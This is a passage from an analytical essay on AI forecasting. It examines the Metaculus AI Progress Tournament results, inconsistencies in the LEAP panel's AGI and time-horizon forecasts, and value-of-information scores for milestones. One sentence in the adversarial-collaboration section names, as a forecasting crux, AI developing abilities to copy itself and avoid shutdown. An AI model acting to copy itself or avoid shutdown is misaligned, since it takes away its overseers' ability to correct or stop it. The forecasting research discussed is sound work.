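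*The next five years* doesn't estimate how far a timeline should move either. If the pattern Hobbhahn found is 1.2 times as likely if timelines are short as if they aren't, a reader who gave short timelines a 30% chance should move to 34%. This ratio is invented, but it seems generous for a small average rise across 20 noisy lines. Ege Erdil, another winner of the contest, argued that evidence would have to be about six times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other before someone should suppose that economic growth might accelerate within about 20 years. Erdil thought AI progress, though impressive, had not yet provided evidence that strong.

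### How the crowd's forecasts turned out

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the funder that commissioned the tournament's questions, published an analysis of the results in July 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by that June. For each one, Prieto took the crowd's probability distribution when forecasting closed and checked where the actual result fell within it. If a crowd has no bias, the results should be spread evenly, with about a quarter in each quarter of the distribution. Prieto found no sign of bias across the 69 questions as a whole.

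That overall result hides errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. Of 32 benchmark results, 15 were in the top quarter of the crowd's distribution, compared with about eight if the crowd had been unbiased. Of 17 paper counts, 15 were below the crowd's median. Several questions in each group cover the same benchmark or field at different dates, so the evidence is weaker than these totals suggest.

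For Hobbhahn's four categories, this changes the following:

| Category | What Hobbhahn took as a sign of faster progress | What happened on the resolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | The crowd expected more of them | There were fewer than the crowd expected |
| Compute | The crowd's forecasts were above the historical trend | Growth was slower than the crowd expected |
| Benchmarks | Results had beaten the crowd's forecasts | Results continued to beat them on the whole |
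| Economic indicators | The medians had risen slightly | Results were slightly below the forecasts, possibly by chance |

The results don't all point to the same conclusion, although Hobbhahn wrote that all the angles did. Part of the shortfall in papers was already visible at the time. Metaculus counted 3,375 reinforcement learning papers for the year to January 14, 2022, against a median forecast of 4,031. That question resolved on January 18, three weeks before the contest opened. In the conclusion, Hobbhahn treats benchmark results above the forecasts as evidence of speed but doesn't mention this shortfall. Safety papers also fell short over the two years to February 2023, when Metaculus counted 1,211 against a median forecast of 1,464.

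The crowd expected the largest training run by February 2023 to use about 57,000 petaflop/s-days, but the actual figure was about 31,700. (One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.) The crowd was therefore wrong to exceed the historical trend by as much as it did. Its worst compute forecasts were for the performance of graphics processors per dollar. Shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up prices, which gives little reason to expect AGI later. Similarly, the crowd's median forecast for Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was 75% too high, largely because the stock market fell in 2022.

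Prieto considered whether AI was improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lagged. That would fit the view of sceptics who think benchmarks exaggerate progress towards AGI. But Prieto doubted that the other indicators measured AI's effects well enough to show this. Some compute questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Paper counts over a few months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

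The best case for Hobbhahn's verdict therefore rests on benchmarks, where the crowd did underestimate progress. But some of the results that surprised the crowd fit the long-run trend. In February 2021 the crowd's median forecast for the COCO record in mid-June was 57.4, almost no improvement. A paper beat the record about a month later, and by the deadline the record had reached 58.7, in line with several years of steady gains. On some other questions too, forecasters appear to have concluded from a few months without a new record that none was coming. Such errors are a reason to give this crowd less weight on short-range benchmark questions, but they don't show that AI progress had sped up.

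Records can also stop improving for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The best exact-match score on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94% in both June 2021 and February 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in between, probably because researchers had lost interest in the test. Hobbhahn had anticipated a similar problem with questions that excluded extra training data, predicting that most future models would use such data and so most gains might come in categories the questions didn't cover.

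Prieto also found that the crowd had done rather poorly overall. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions. (Spreading probability evenly over a question's range would score zero.) The comparison is somewhat harsh, since many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved. Forecasts made about two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead, which is mildly encouraging for longer-range forecasts, but none of the forecasts for 2026 had resolved yet.

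### The questions for 2026

Hobbhahn's questions for 2026 end a little before spring 2027, when the essay will be five years old. As of December 5, 2026, none of the questions in the table has resolved, so nobody can yet say how accurate the crowd was.

| Metaculus question | Last median available | Resolution due |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers, 2021 through 2026 | 7,121 | December 31, 2026 |
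| Reinforcement learning papers, January 2021 to January 1, 2027 | about 35,600 | December 31, 2026 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 93.7% | December 13, 2026 |
| miniImageNet accuracy with one example per category | 90.5% | December 13, 2026 |
| Object Detection Performance Index | 188 | December 13, 2026 |
| Image Classification Performance Index | 204 | December 13, 2026 |

Some of these forecasts now look too high. The image classification index rose from 120.9 in June 2021 to 128.9 in February 2023. At that pace it would reach about 147 by mid-December 2026, below the crowd's median of 204 and its 25th percentile of 176. Growth may not be linear, but it would have to speed up a great deal to reach either figure. The miniImageNet record was 86.11% in February 2023 and had not changed by December 2024, when the crowd's median was 88.1%. If these questions resolve low, the crowd will have overestimated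 progress on those benchmarks during years in which AI improved enormously. The most likely reason would be that researchers had moved on to other tests.

Compute forecasts are harder to prove wrong. Metaculus's median forecast for the largest training run is 6.07 million petaflop/s-days, or roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for the earlier of the two dates still to resolve. The middle half of the crowd's distribution runs from 976,000 to 44.4 million, so any result within a 45-fold range would look reasonable. For the combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers, the median is 21 exaflop/s (billion billion operations per second) for the earlier of the two open dates. The total was 18.74 in June 2026, up from 14.99 six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That forecast may well be close, but Prieto's doubt about what supercomputers have to do with AI would still apply.

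Hobbhahn's check also requires comparing the results with the crowd's medians from early 2022, when the essay was written. All the questions in the table except the ImageNet one closed between February and April 2025, so their final medians include about three years of later revisions.

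## Whether a crowd's timelines already include its near-term forecasts

The experts who gave 2050 as their date for AGI also predicted, in the same survey, a 3.4-hour time horizon by December. If they think fast progress on software tasks brings AGI closer, their AGI date presumably reflects that already. If they don't, a reader who trusts them should probably accept their judgment. Either way, the 3.4-hour forecast seems to add no evidence about when AGI will arrive beyond the panel's AGI forecast.

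This argument holds only if the same people made both forecasts and their answers are coherent, meaning they would still give the same AGI date after working out what their near-term forecasts imply. Even then, it applies only to what they expected at the time, not to results that later surprised them.

Some forecasters reason the way the argument assumes. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development. Both groups agreed that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would barely change their estimates, because many of them already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. Evidence that AI outdid human researchers on month-long open-ended projects would change their estimates more, bringing the medians to 20.5% for experts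 and 18% for superforecasters. But a failure to saturate RE-Bench could still be informative. Someone who is nearly sure that AI will saturate it by 2027, and who thinks an acceleration is unlikely otherwise, should lower their estimate a good deal if that doesn't happen.

### Are they the same people?

LEAP comes closest to meeting this condition, because its organisers asked for the time-horizon and AGI forecasts together in Wave 8, the survey of April and May 2026. Comparisons between waves are less exact, because the forecasts were made at different times and some panelists didn't complete both surveys. The panel's FrontierMath forecasts date from Wave 1, in the summer of 2025. Of the 399 experts and superforecasters who completed at least one of the first three waves, 264, or about two-thirds, completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8. According to Murphy and colleagues, the number of experts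 finishing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

In the XPT the overlap was much smaller. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Hadshar reports that only 27 to 32 of the superforecasters and 12 to 15 of the experts answered its question about AGI, depending on the year. Only five of those experts specialised in AI. On Metaculus, where people pick their own questions, someone who forecast the ImageNet record may never have looked at the AGI question. A near-term forecast from such a crowd can contain information that its timeline lacks, because different people made the two forecasts.

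### LEAP's answers side by side

LEAP's AGI question is unusual because a vote of its panelists would settle it. The organisers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The median superforecaster gave the same 80% as the experts, but 2047 instead of 2050. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier, assuming it happens before 2100. Because the question is about a vote, a panelist who expects colleagues to take five years to accept that AGI exists should give a date five years later than their own date for AGI, while one who expects hype to fool the panel should give an earlier one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the panel as a three-year project, so it isn't clear who would be voting in 2050.

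The organisers also asked when a model would first have an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates can be checked against the same survey's forecasts for the end of 2026, which concern the same benchmark.

The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, a gain of 1.9 hours in a little over eight months. If it kept growing by the same proportion, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. If it only kept adding 1.9 hours every eight months, which would be a marked slowdown, it would reach eight hours around September 2028. The superforecasters, who expected 3.5 hours by December, gave a date that fits this. The experts' date of 2030 makes sense only if progress slows sharply right after December. The public expected the horizon to double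 to 3 hours within eight months and then take another decade or so to reach eight hours.

Many panelists probably answered the two questions separately, using the recent trend for December and choosing a comfortable-sounding year for the other. Two other explanations seem less likely but could account for some of the mismatch. The medians may come from different people, and some panelists may have doubted that METR could measure a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours, since its 50% horizon would probably be above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. If a panel's forecasts for one benchmark don't fit together, there is little reason to assume that its AGI date takes them into account.

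In both groups' forecasts, AGI comes about 20 years after the eight-hour horizon. That gap could be a considered view, since most office work is unlike METR's software tasks. The written explanations that Murphy and colleagues collected in Wave 1 suggest that some panelists had considered METR's trend when forecasting AGI and others may not have. One panelist used the trend to predict that AI would do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s, and gave 2030 as a median for AGI, but called the date "mostly an intuitive guess". Another made a similar prediction from the trend but concluded that it meant only moderate progress. A third thought that events since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Moving the first panelist's date earlier because of time horizons would clearly count the same evidence twice, but it might not for someone whose AGI date came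 from a general feeling about technology.

Differences between superforecasters and experts give the coherence premise some support. In the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall. By Wave 8, they expected the eight-hour horizon two years sooner than experts did, and AGI three years sooner. The superforecasters' near-term and long-term views seem to have moved together.

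### How far the panel's long-run views have moved

The long-run question that the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists answered for a second time in Wave 8 was about AI's impact by 2040, not the date of AGI, although the report's title describes an update of AI timelines. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which has ten levels and was devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who completed both waves, the average expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

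It is hard to tell from these figures whether the change is small. The scale is roughly logarithmic, and if each level stood for ten times the impact of the one below, 0.20 levels would mean about 1.6 times the impact and 0.39 levels about 2.5 times. Probabilities are easier to judge. In Wave 1 the experts gave AI an average 32% chance of reaching at least level 9 by 2040, and in Wave 8 they gave it 35%. Their odds rose by a factor of about 1.14. They responded as if nine months of news about AI were only 1.14 times as likely in a world where AI will rival agriculture by 2040 as in a world where it won't. (The two averages cover somewhat different sets of experts, so the ratio is rough.)

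Over the same period, AI did far better on some benchmarks than the panel had expected. In Wave 1, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert forecast 75% by 2030. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. So when panelists returned to the impact question in April 2026, the score had already passed his forecast for the end of that year.

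Something similar happened on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In Wave 4, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader who commented on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The top four models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The 2030 forecast was poor, because solving four more problems was enough to reach it, but the episode is little evidence about AGI.

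The FrontierMath surprise also comes partly from LEAP's panel rather than from AI. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in AI Digest's survey was basically right about FrontierMath in 2025. Anyone who shared that forecast had no reason to shorten their timeline when the 2025 score came in, however wrong LEAP's panelists were.

Whether the panel changed its forecast too little depends on what its members think benchmarks show. The impact question is about AI's effect on society, where the surprises were smaller. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. A panelist who gives most weight to these measures could reasonably have changed their forecast very little, but one who thinks that ability in mathematics and programming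 drives AI's later impact should have changed it by more than a factor of 1.14.

The panel's other answers imply that its members think the next few years matter for the long run. In Waves 9 and 10, the organisers asked for forecasts that assumed either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Rapid progress here means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains, which is far more than a high score on FrontierMath. Still, people whose forecasts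 for 2100 differ this much between the two scenarios can't consistently treat evidence about the speed of progress before 2030 as irrelevant.

The changes in individual panelists' answers also make it doubtful that the average reflects careful updating. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. A whole level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Some of the people who went down may have had good reasons, but such large drops are surprising after nine months in which AI kept beating the panel's benchmark forecasts. Many of them probably just gave a different answer to a hard question the second time. So far this noise looks at least as large as the trend, though Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveying the same panel repeatedly may help to separate genuine updating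 from noise.

Waves 9 and 10 produced no new AGI date, and Wave 10 closed on July 7, 2026. The 2050 forecast is therefore older than the 94% on FrontierMath. It also predates September 2026, when, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert had given that only a 20% chance of happening by 2030.

### Several timelines from one crowd

A crowd may have more than one timeline. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for AI that can do every task and 2116 for AI that can do every occupation. Both dates can follow from the same view of the next five years only if decades really separate the two achievements. If they don't, at least one of the dates fails to reflect what the researchers expect in the near term, and the survey doesn't show which.

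Wording doesn't always have such large effects. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was asked. That difference is noticeable but modest. Dates for full automation seem especially sensitive to wording. LEAP's definition of AGI mentions both occupations and tasks, and a question about tasks alone might well have produced a date earlier than 2050.

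In a second case, the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance during the tournament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and about 75% by 2100. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. A straight line between the two tournament forecasts would give about 42% by 2070. The experts' median also fell, from 45.5% by 2050 to 25% by 2070. ChatGPT came out during the follow-up, so news about AI can hardly explain the drop.

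Different definitions may explain part of the drop from 21% to 13%. In the follow-up, AGI meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a transformation of the world on that scale. Bostrom might affirm AGI long before either happened. The respondents also differ. Hadshar compares the follow-up with the tournament answers of people who took part in both, but only 26 to 31 superforecasters gave those answers, while 78 answered the follow-up. Most of the 78 had not answered the tournament's AGI question. The follow-up also offered no rewards and involved no discussion. The drop is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that any individual was incoherent.

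Two other answers in the same follow-up come much closer to proof. Both were probabilities that world GDP would, in some year, be more than 15% above its previous record. One question presented this as the definition of transformative AI and asked about 2070, while the other asked about 2100 without that definition. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. Yet the median superforecaster gave 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, and the median expert gave 16% and 10%. Each question had answers from 78 superforecasters and 58 experts. If they were the same people, some of them must have given a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, because the medians couldn't be in this order if everyone had been consistent. Perhaps the mention of AI made explosive growth easier to imagine.

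LEAP had a problem of this kind in Wave 1. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description in 2030. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, and the first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23%.

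The organisers corrected the wording. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the question itself, saying that researchers will be able to score the answers in 2030 and that it separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that panelist expects colleagues to say. Those are decent reasons to include it, but titotal notes that one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it, and others probably did the same. If so, the 23% mixes answers to different questions, and comparing it with the panel's benchmark forecasts can't show whether the panel is coherent.

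Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which seems right. The problem is less severe for the AGI question in Wave 8, because forecasters gave the probability of a majority rather than the size of a vote.

### When a near-term forecast can correct a timeline

A reader who adopts LEAP's 2050 date and then moves it earlier because the same panel expected 3.4 hours is double counting. The panel's incoherence doesn't justify the move either, because it means nobody knows how much near-term progress the 2050 date includes, and that could be too much as easily as too little. A reader can instead build a separate timeline from the near-term forecasts and their own view of how those milestones relate to AGI, then use it in place of the panel's date or settle somewhere between the two.

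Double counting is harder to excuse when forecasters calculate their timelines from near-term data. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons in its model, and new measurements helped move its dates for the Automated Coder earlier. Anyone who starts from the newer date and moves it earlier again because of the same measurements counts them twice.

The risk is smaller when the near-term forecasts come from different people, or from the same people at a later date. If LEAP's panelists forecast time horizons for the end of 2027 in a later wave, their answers will reflect what they have learned since May 2026, which the panel's 2050 date can't include. This is clearest for results that surprised the panel after it gave its timeline.

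The panel's own forecasts put some limits on how far such a surprise should move its AGI timeline. The experts' medians imply a roughly 20% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039, a quarter of the 80% for this century. They also gave a 50% chance that the time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. An expert who holds both views might give AGI by 2039 a 35% chance if the horizon reaches eight hours in time and a 5% chance if it doesn't. These two figures are invented, but they average to the required 20%. If the Mythos score raises this expert's probability of an eight-hour horizon by 2030 to 80%, their probability of AGI by 2039 should rise to 29%. The panel's probability of AGI rises by about 1.8 percentage points a year between 2039 and 2050, so a nine-point increase corresponds to a timeline about five years shorter.

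An expert with conditional figures of 22% and 18% would also start at 20%, but the same news would raise their forecast only to about 21%, which moves their timeline by less than a year. Both experts are coherent, and either could have given the forecasts that LEAP published.

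## How much a single milestone is expected to reveal

Value of information measures how far a person expects the answer to one question to move their belief about another. Suppose one expert's probability of AGI by 2039 would end up at 35% or 5%, depending on whether time horizons reach eight hours by 2030, while another's would end up at 22% or 18%. The first expert has good reason to follow time horizons, and the second can mostly ignore them. The measure uses the size of each possible change and ignores its direction, because the rises and falls have to cancel on average.

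The version that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If U is the outcome a person ultimately cares about and C is the milestone,

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is zero if the news leaves the person's belief unchanged, and it grows faster and faster as the belief moves.

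Learning whether U itself will happen would have the maximum value, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the person's current probability for U. Dividing a milestone's value by this maximum gives a percentage that can be compared between someone who starts at 40% and someone who starts at 0.1% and has much less uncertainty to lose.

Both of the experts above start at 20% and give the eight-hour horizon a 50% chance. The milestone scores 15.5% of the maximum for the expert who would move 15 points either way, and 0.25% for the one who would move two. The score rises roughly with the square of the move, so a low score can make a milestone seem less informative than it is. For example, a nine-point move in either direction would score only about 5%.

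A dramatic milestone can score low because it probably won't happen. In the earlier worked example, a milestone with a 52% chance of happening scores 11.6%. It would move the reader's probability of short timelines from 30% to 46% if it happened, and to 12.5% if it didn't. A demonstration that would move the same reader to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, scores 1.3%, because the reader will almost certainly not see it and will drop only to 29.4%. Even if the demonstration would prove that timelines were short, it would score only 2%.

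### Interviews in search of better questions

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". McCaslin and colleagues looked for some by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability a lot and were at least 10% likely. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

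Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions. Thirteen of the questions went into longer surveys, along with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also answered some of them, though only four to six responded to each question. The table gives average scores for a selection of the questions, as percentages of the maximum.

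| Question | Where it came from | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling, or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
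| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% | Not asked |
| AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2030, AI buys more than $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |

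None of the ten platform questions scored above 0.28% with the superforecasters, and nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Because the score squares the change in probability, they would move a forecaster's probability roughly three times as far.

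The comparison makes the interview questions look somewhat better than they are. Most of them were chosen for the longer survey because they had done well in the quick round, often with the same eight superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen because many people had answered them. People answer a question about whether AI can make a film because they are curious about that, not because the answer would tell them much about extinction.

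One forecaster's answer also accounts for much of the gap. This person gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems keeping many people from voting or using their money, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For them, the question scored 25% of the maximum. An event this unlikely can score so highly because the forecaster thought extinction was even less likely, and about half of their probability of extinction came from that scenario. Without that answer, the interview questions for 2030 would be about six times as informative as the platform ones, instead of nine.

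With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The forecasters' views also changed for reasons the questions didn't cover. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. About three-quarters of the group's answers had implied that a milestone would multiply the probability of extinction by at most 1.5.

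### What sceptics and worriers agreed to watch

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It reports that 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it spent eight weeks debating the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though several participants attributed their changes to events outside the project.

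The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change their minds. Most of these would resolve by 2030. The institute calculated how much it expected each answer to narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

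Learning the answers to questions about near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities would have changed forecasts little. At least half of each group would not have changed their forecast at all on learning whether US economic growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030. The same was true of whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps by itself. For the concerned group, at least, this may be because the questions resolve so soon. For that group's median member, a question about whether the economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070 scored nearly 9% of the maximum.

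Both groups found it highly informative to know whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is most likely because a change of mind by people whose judgment they trust would signal surprising new information. If so, a reader may learn more from a crowd's revision of its long-run forecast than from any one of the results that led to it.

### From extinction to timelines

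Both studies measured how much a milestone reveals about extinction or permanent collapse, not about when AGI will arrive. These questions differ because AGI could arrive early without causing a catastrophe. A benchmark result may be good evidence about timelines but weak evidence about whether developers will keep AI under control or how governments will respond.

Suppose the reader who gives short timelines a 30% chance thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction if timelines are short and a 2% chance if they are long. If the milestone that scored 11.6% for timelines bears on extinction only through timelines, it scores only 1.2% for extinction. Before scaling, any such milestone can't carry more information about extinction than about timelines. The low scores in the two studies would then be weak evidence of how valuable the same questions are for forecasting AGI.

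The same thing happened with real forecasters on the question about parity with human intelligence before 2040. The question is close to being a timeline itself, yet it scored just 0.14% with the superforecasters, who gave parity a 53% chance and on average wouldn't have changed their probability of extinction if it happened. If learning that human-level AI had arrived would tell them so little about extinction, their low scores for benchmarks can't show that benchmarks reveal little about human-level AI. In the adversarial collaboration, too, the two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after advanced AI arrived. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

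There are still reasons to expect many milestones to be weak evidence about timelines. A milestone that is nearly certain to happen, or nearly certain not to, will score low unless the less likely result would greatly change people's timelines. A question's popularity is also a poor guide to how informative it is about AGI, as it is for extinction. The two groups did disagree about one kind of timeline, which was when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics had seen near-term capabilities as strong evidence about that date, those capabilities should probably have affected their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 more than they did.

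The ranking of questions is even less likely than the scores to carry over to timelines. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, such as AI causing a million deaths. These bear directly on how dangerous AI is, but a fairly limited system in control of dangerous equipment might cause such a disaster decades before AGI.

### A milestone closer to its target

A forecast of the threefold acceleration in METR's 2025 pilot study, which the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run, is much closer to a timeline forecast. The eight experts and ten superforecasters had to judge the acceleration by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. It measures how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match a newer model. The acceleration would count if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period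 before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

METR reports that the experts had a median of 20% and the superforecasters 8% before they assumed anything about AI's research abilities. If AI outdid human researchers on month-long projects, those medians would move to 20.5% and 18%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 12 points to 2.5, a far larger share of the gap than the 5% closed in the adversarial collaboration. Nearly all of the movement would come from the superforecasters. The experts may have already expected such research abilities, or changes in opposite directions may have left their median almost unchanged.

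The same participants disagreed much more persistently about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. These forecasters therefore found a milestone in AI research quite informative about the pace of AI, but assuming a faster pace did little to settle their dispute about its effects on the world. This contrast is the best evidence that the weak results for extinction don't carry over to timelines, although it comes from 18 people, some of whom seem to have understood the questions differently.

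The pilot's figures alone don't make the month-long projects a high-value milestone. A superforecaster with the group's median answers would raise their forecast from 8% to 18% if AI outdid humans on such projects. The question would score about 2% of the maximum if they gave AI a 10% chance of doing so, and about 9% if they gave it a 30% chance. There is also a trade-off between how much a milestone reveals and how early. The experts thought an acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but the acceleration might already have begun by the time a panel agreed.

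### Conditional and causal forecasts

All these scores depend on conditional forecasts, written P(Y|X), which give the probability of an event Y if another event X happens. These are easy to confuse with causal forecasts, written P(Y|do(X)), which give the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. In a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines asking whether the US economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes because an already bad economy helps them win, even if their winning does no harm.

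Someone using milestones to forecast AGI usually wants to answer the conditional question. A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad may be a sign of how close AGI is, even though it doesn't bring AGI any closer. A forecaster who answers the causal question by mistake will give the medal a value of zero. Someone deciding whether to fund a benchmark or pass a law does need to answer the causal question, because forcing a milestone to happen can destroy its value as a sign.

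McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, and some clearly weren't. The superforecasters thought extinction slightly less likely if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, perhaps because such a world would probably have no AGI at all. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot, an alarming incident that might frighten governments into acting. The reply was that very few experts had answered, and that in the adversarial collaboration the concerned group would have been less worried after a series of deadly incidents.

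Even that finding changed when people spent longer on the forecast. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 37% if such incidents happened and 23% if they didn't. In a more carefully worded version that took about an hour, the median was 17% if they happened and still 23% if they didn't. The wording may explain some of the reversal, but it is hard to trust a value-of-information score based on forecasts this unstable.

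People's conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the two possible futures ever happens. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations compete. They save a game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on from there. Causal forecasts can then be scored against what actually happens in the changed game. Knowing about the change slightly improved the average score of each of the nine AI models they compared. When they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, its score barely moved, so it was apparently responding to more than the mere presence of a condition.

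This test covers only causal forecasts. Lee and colleagues plan to test ordinary conditional forecasts by looking at which events occur together across many games, but they had not released that part by June 2026. Their trial with people had only ten participants, who forecast the outcomes of unaltered games and did about as well as if they had given every possible answer equal probability.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI forecasters now match top humans on ordinary questions, but had done significantly worse on conditional ones about a year earlier. They expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They also said that an AI told to pretend it believes in short timelines raises its forecasts on every AI question without really working out what short timelines would imply. So for now, asking an AI for P(milestone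 | short timelines) may be a poor way to find out which milestones are diagnostic.

No one has yet tested whether the human forecasters in *Conditional Trees* change their minds as much as they said they would. Many of their questions resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then.

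## Milestones reached without the ability they were taken to signal

AI can reach a milestone decades earlier than forecast without AGI being any nearer. The milestone may have been easier for machines than forecasters assumed, or it may require an ability that has little use elsewhere. AI companies may also have trained their models so heavily for it that the models improved at little else. In any of these cases, its early arrival is weak evidence for short timelines. Mathematics is the best case to examine. AI researchers had expected the hardest open problems to take AI longer than almost any other milestone, but in 2026 AI solved one of the most famous and helped a mathematician solve another.

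### Later than everything else

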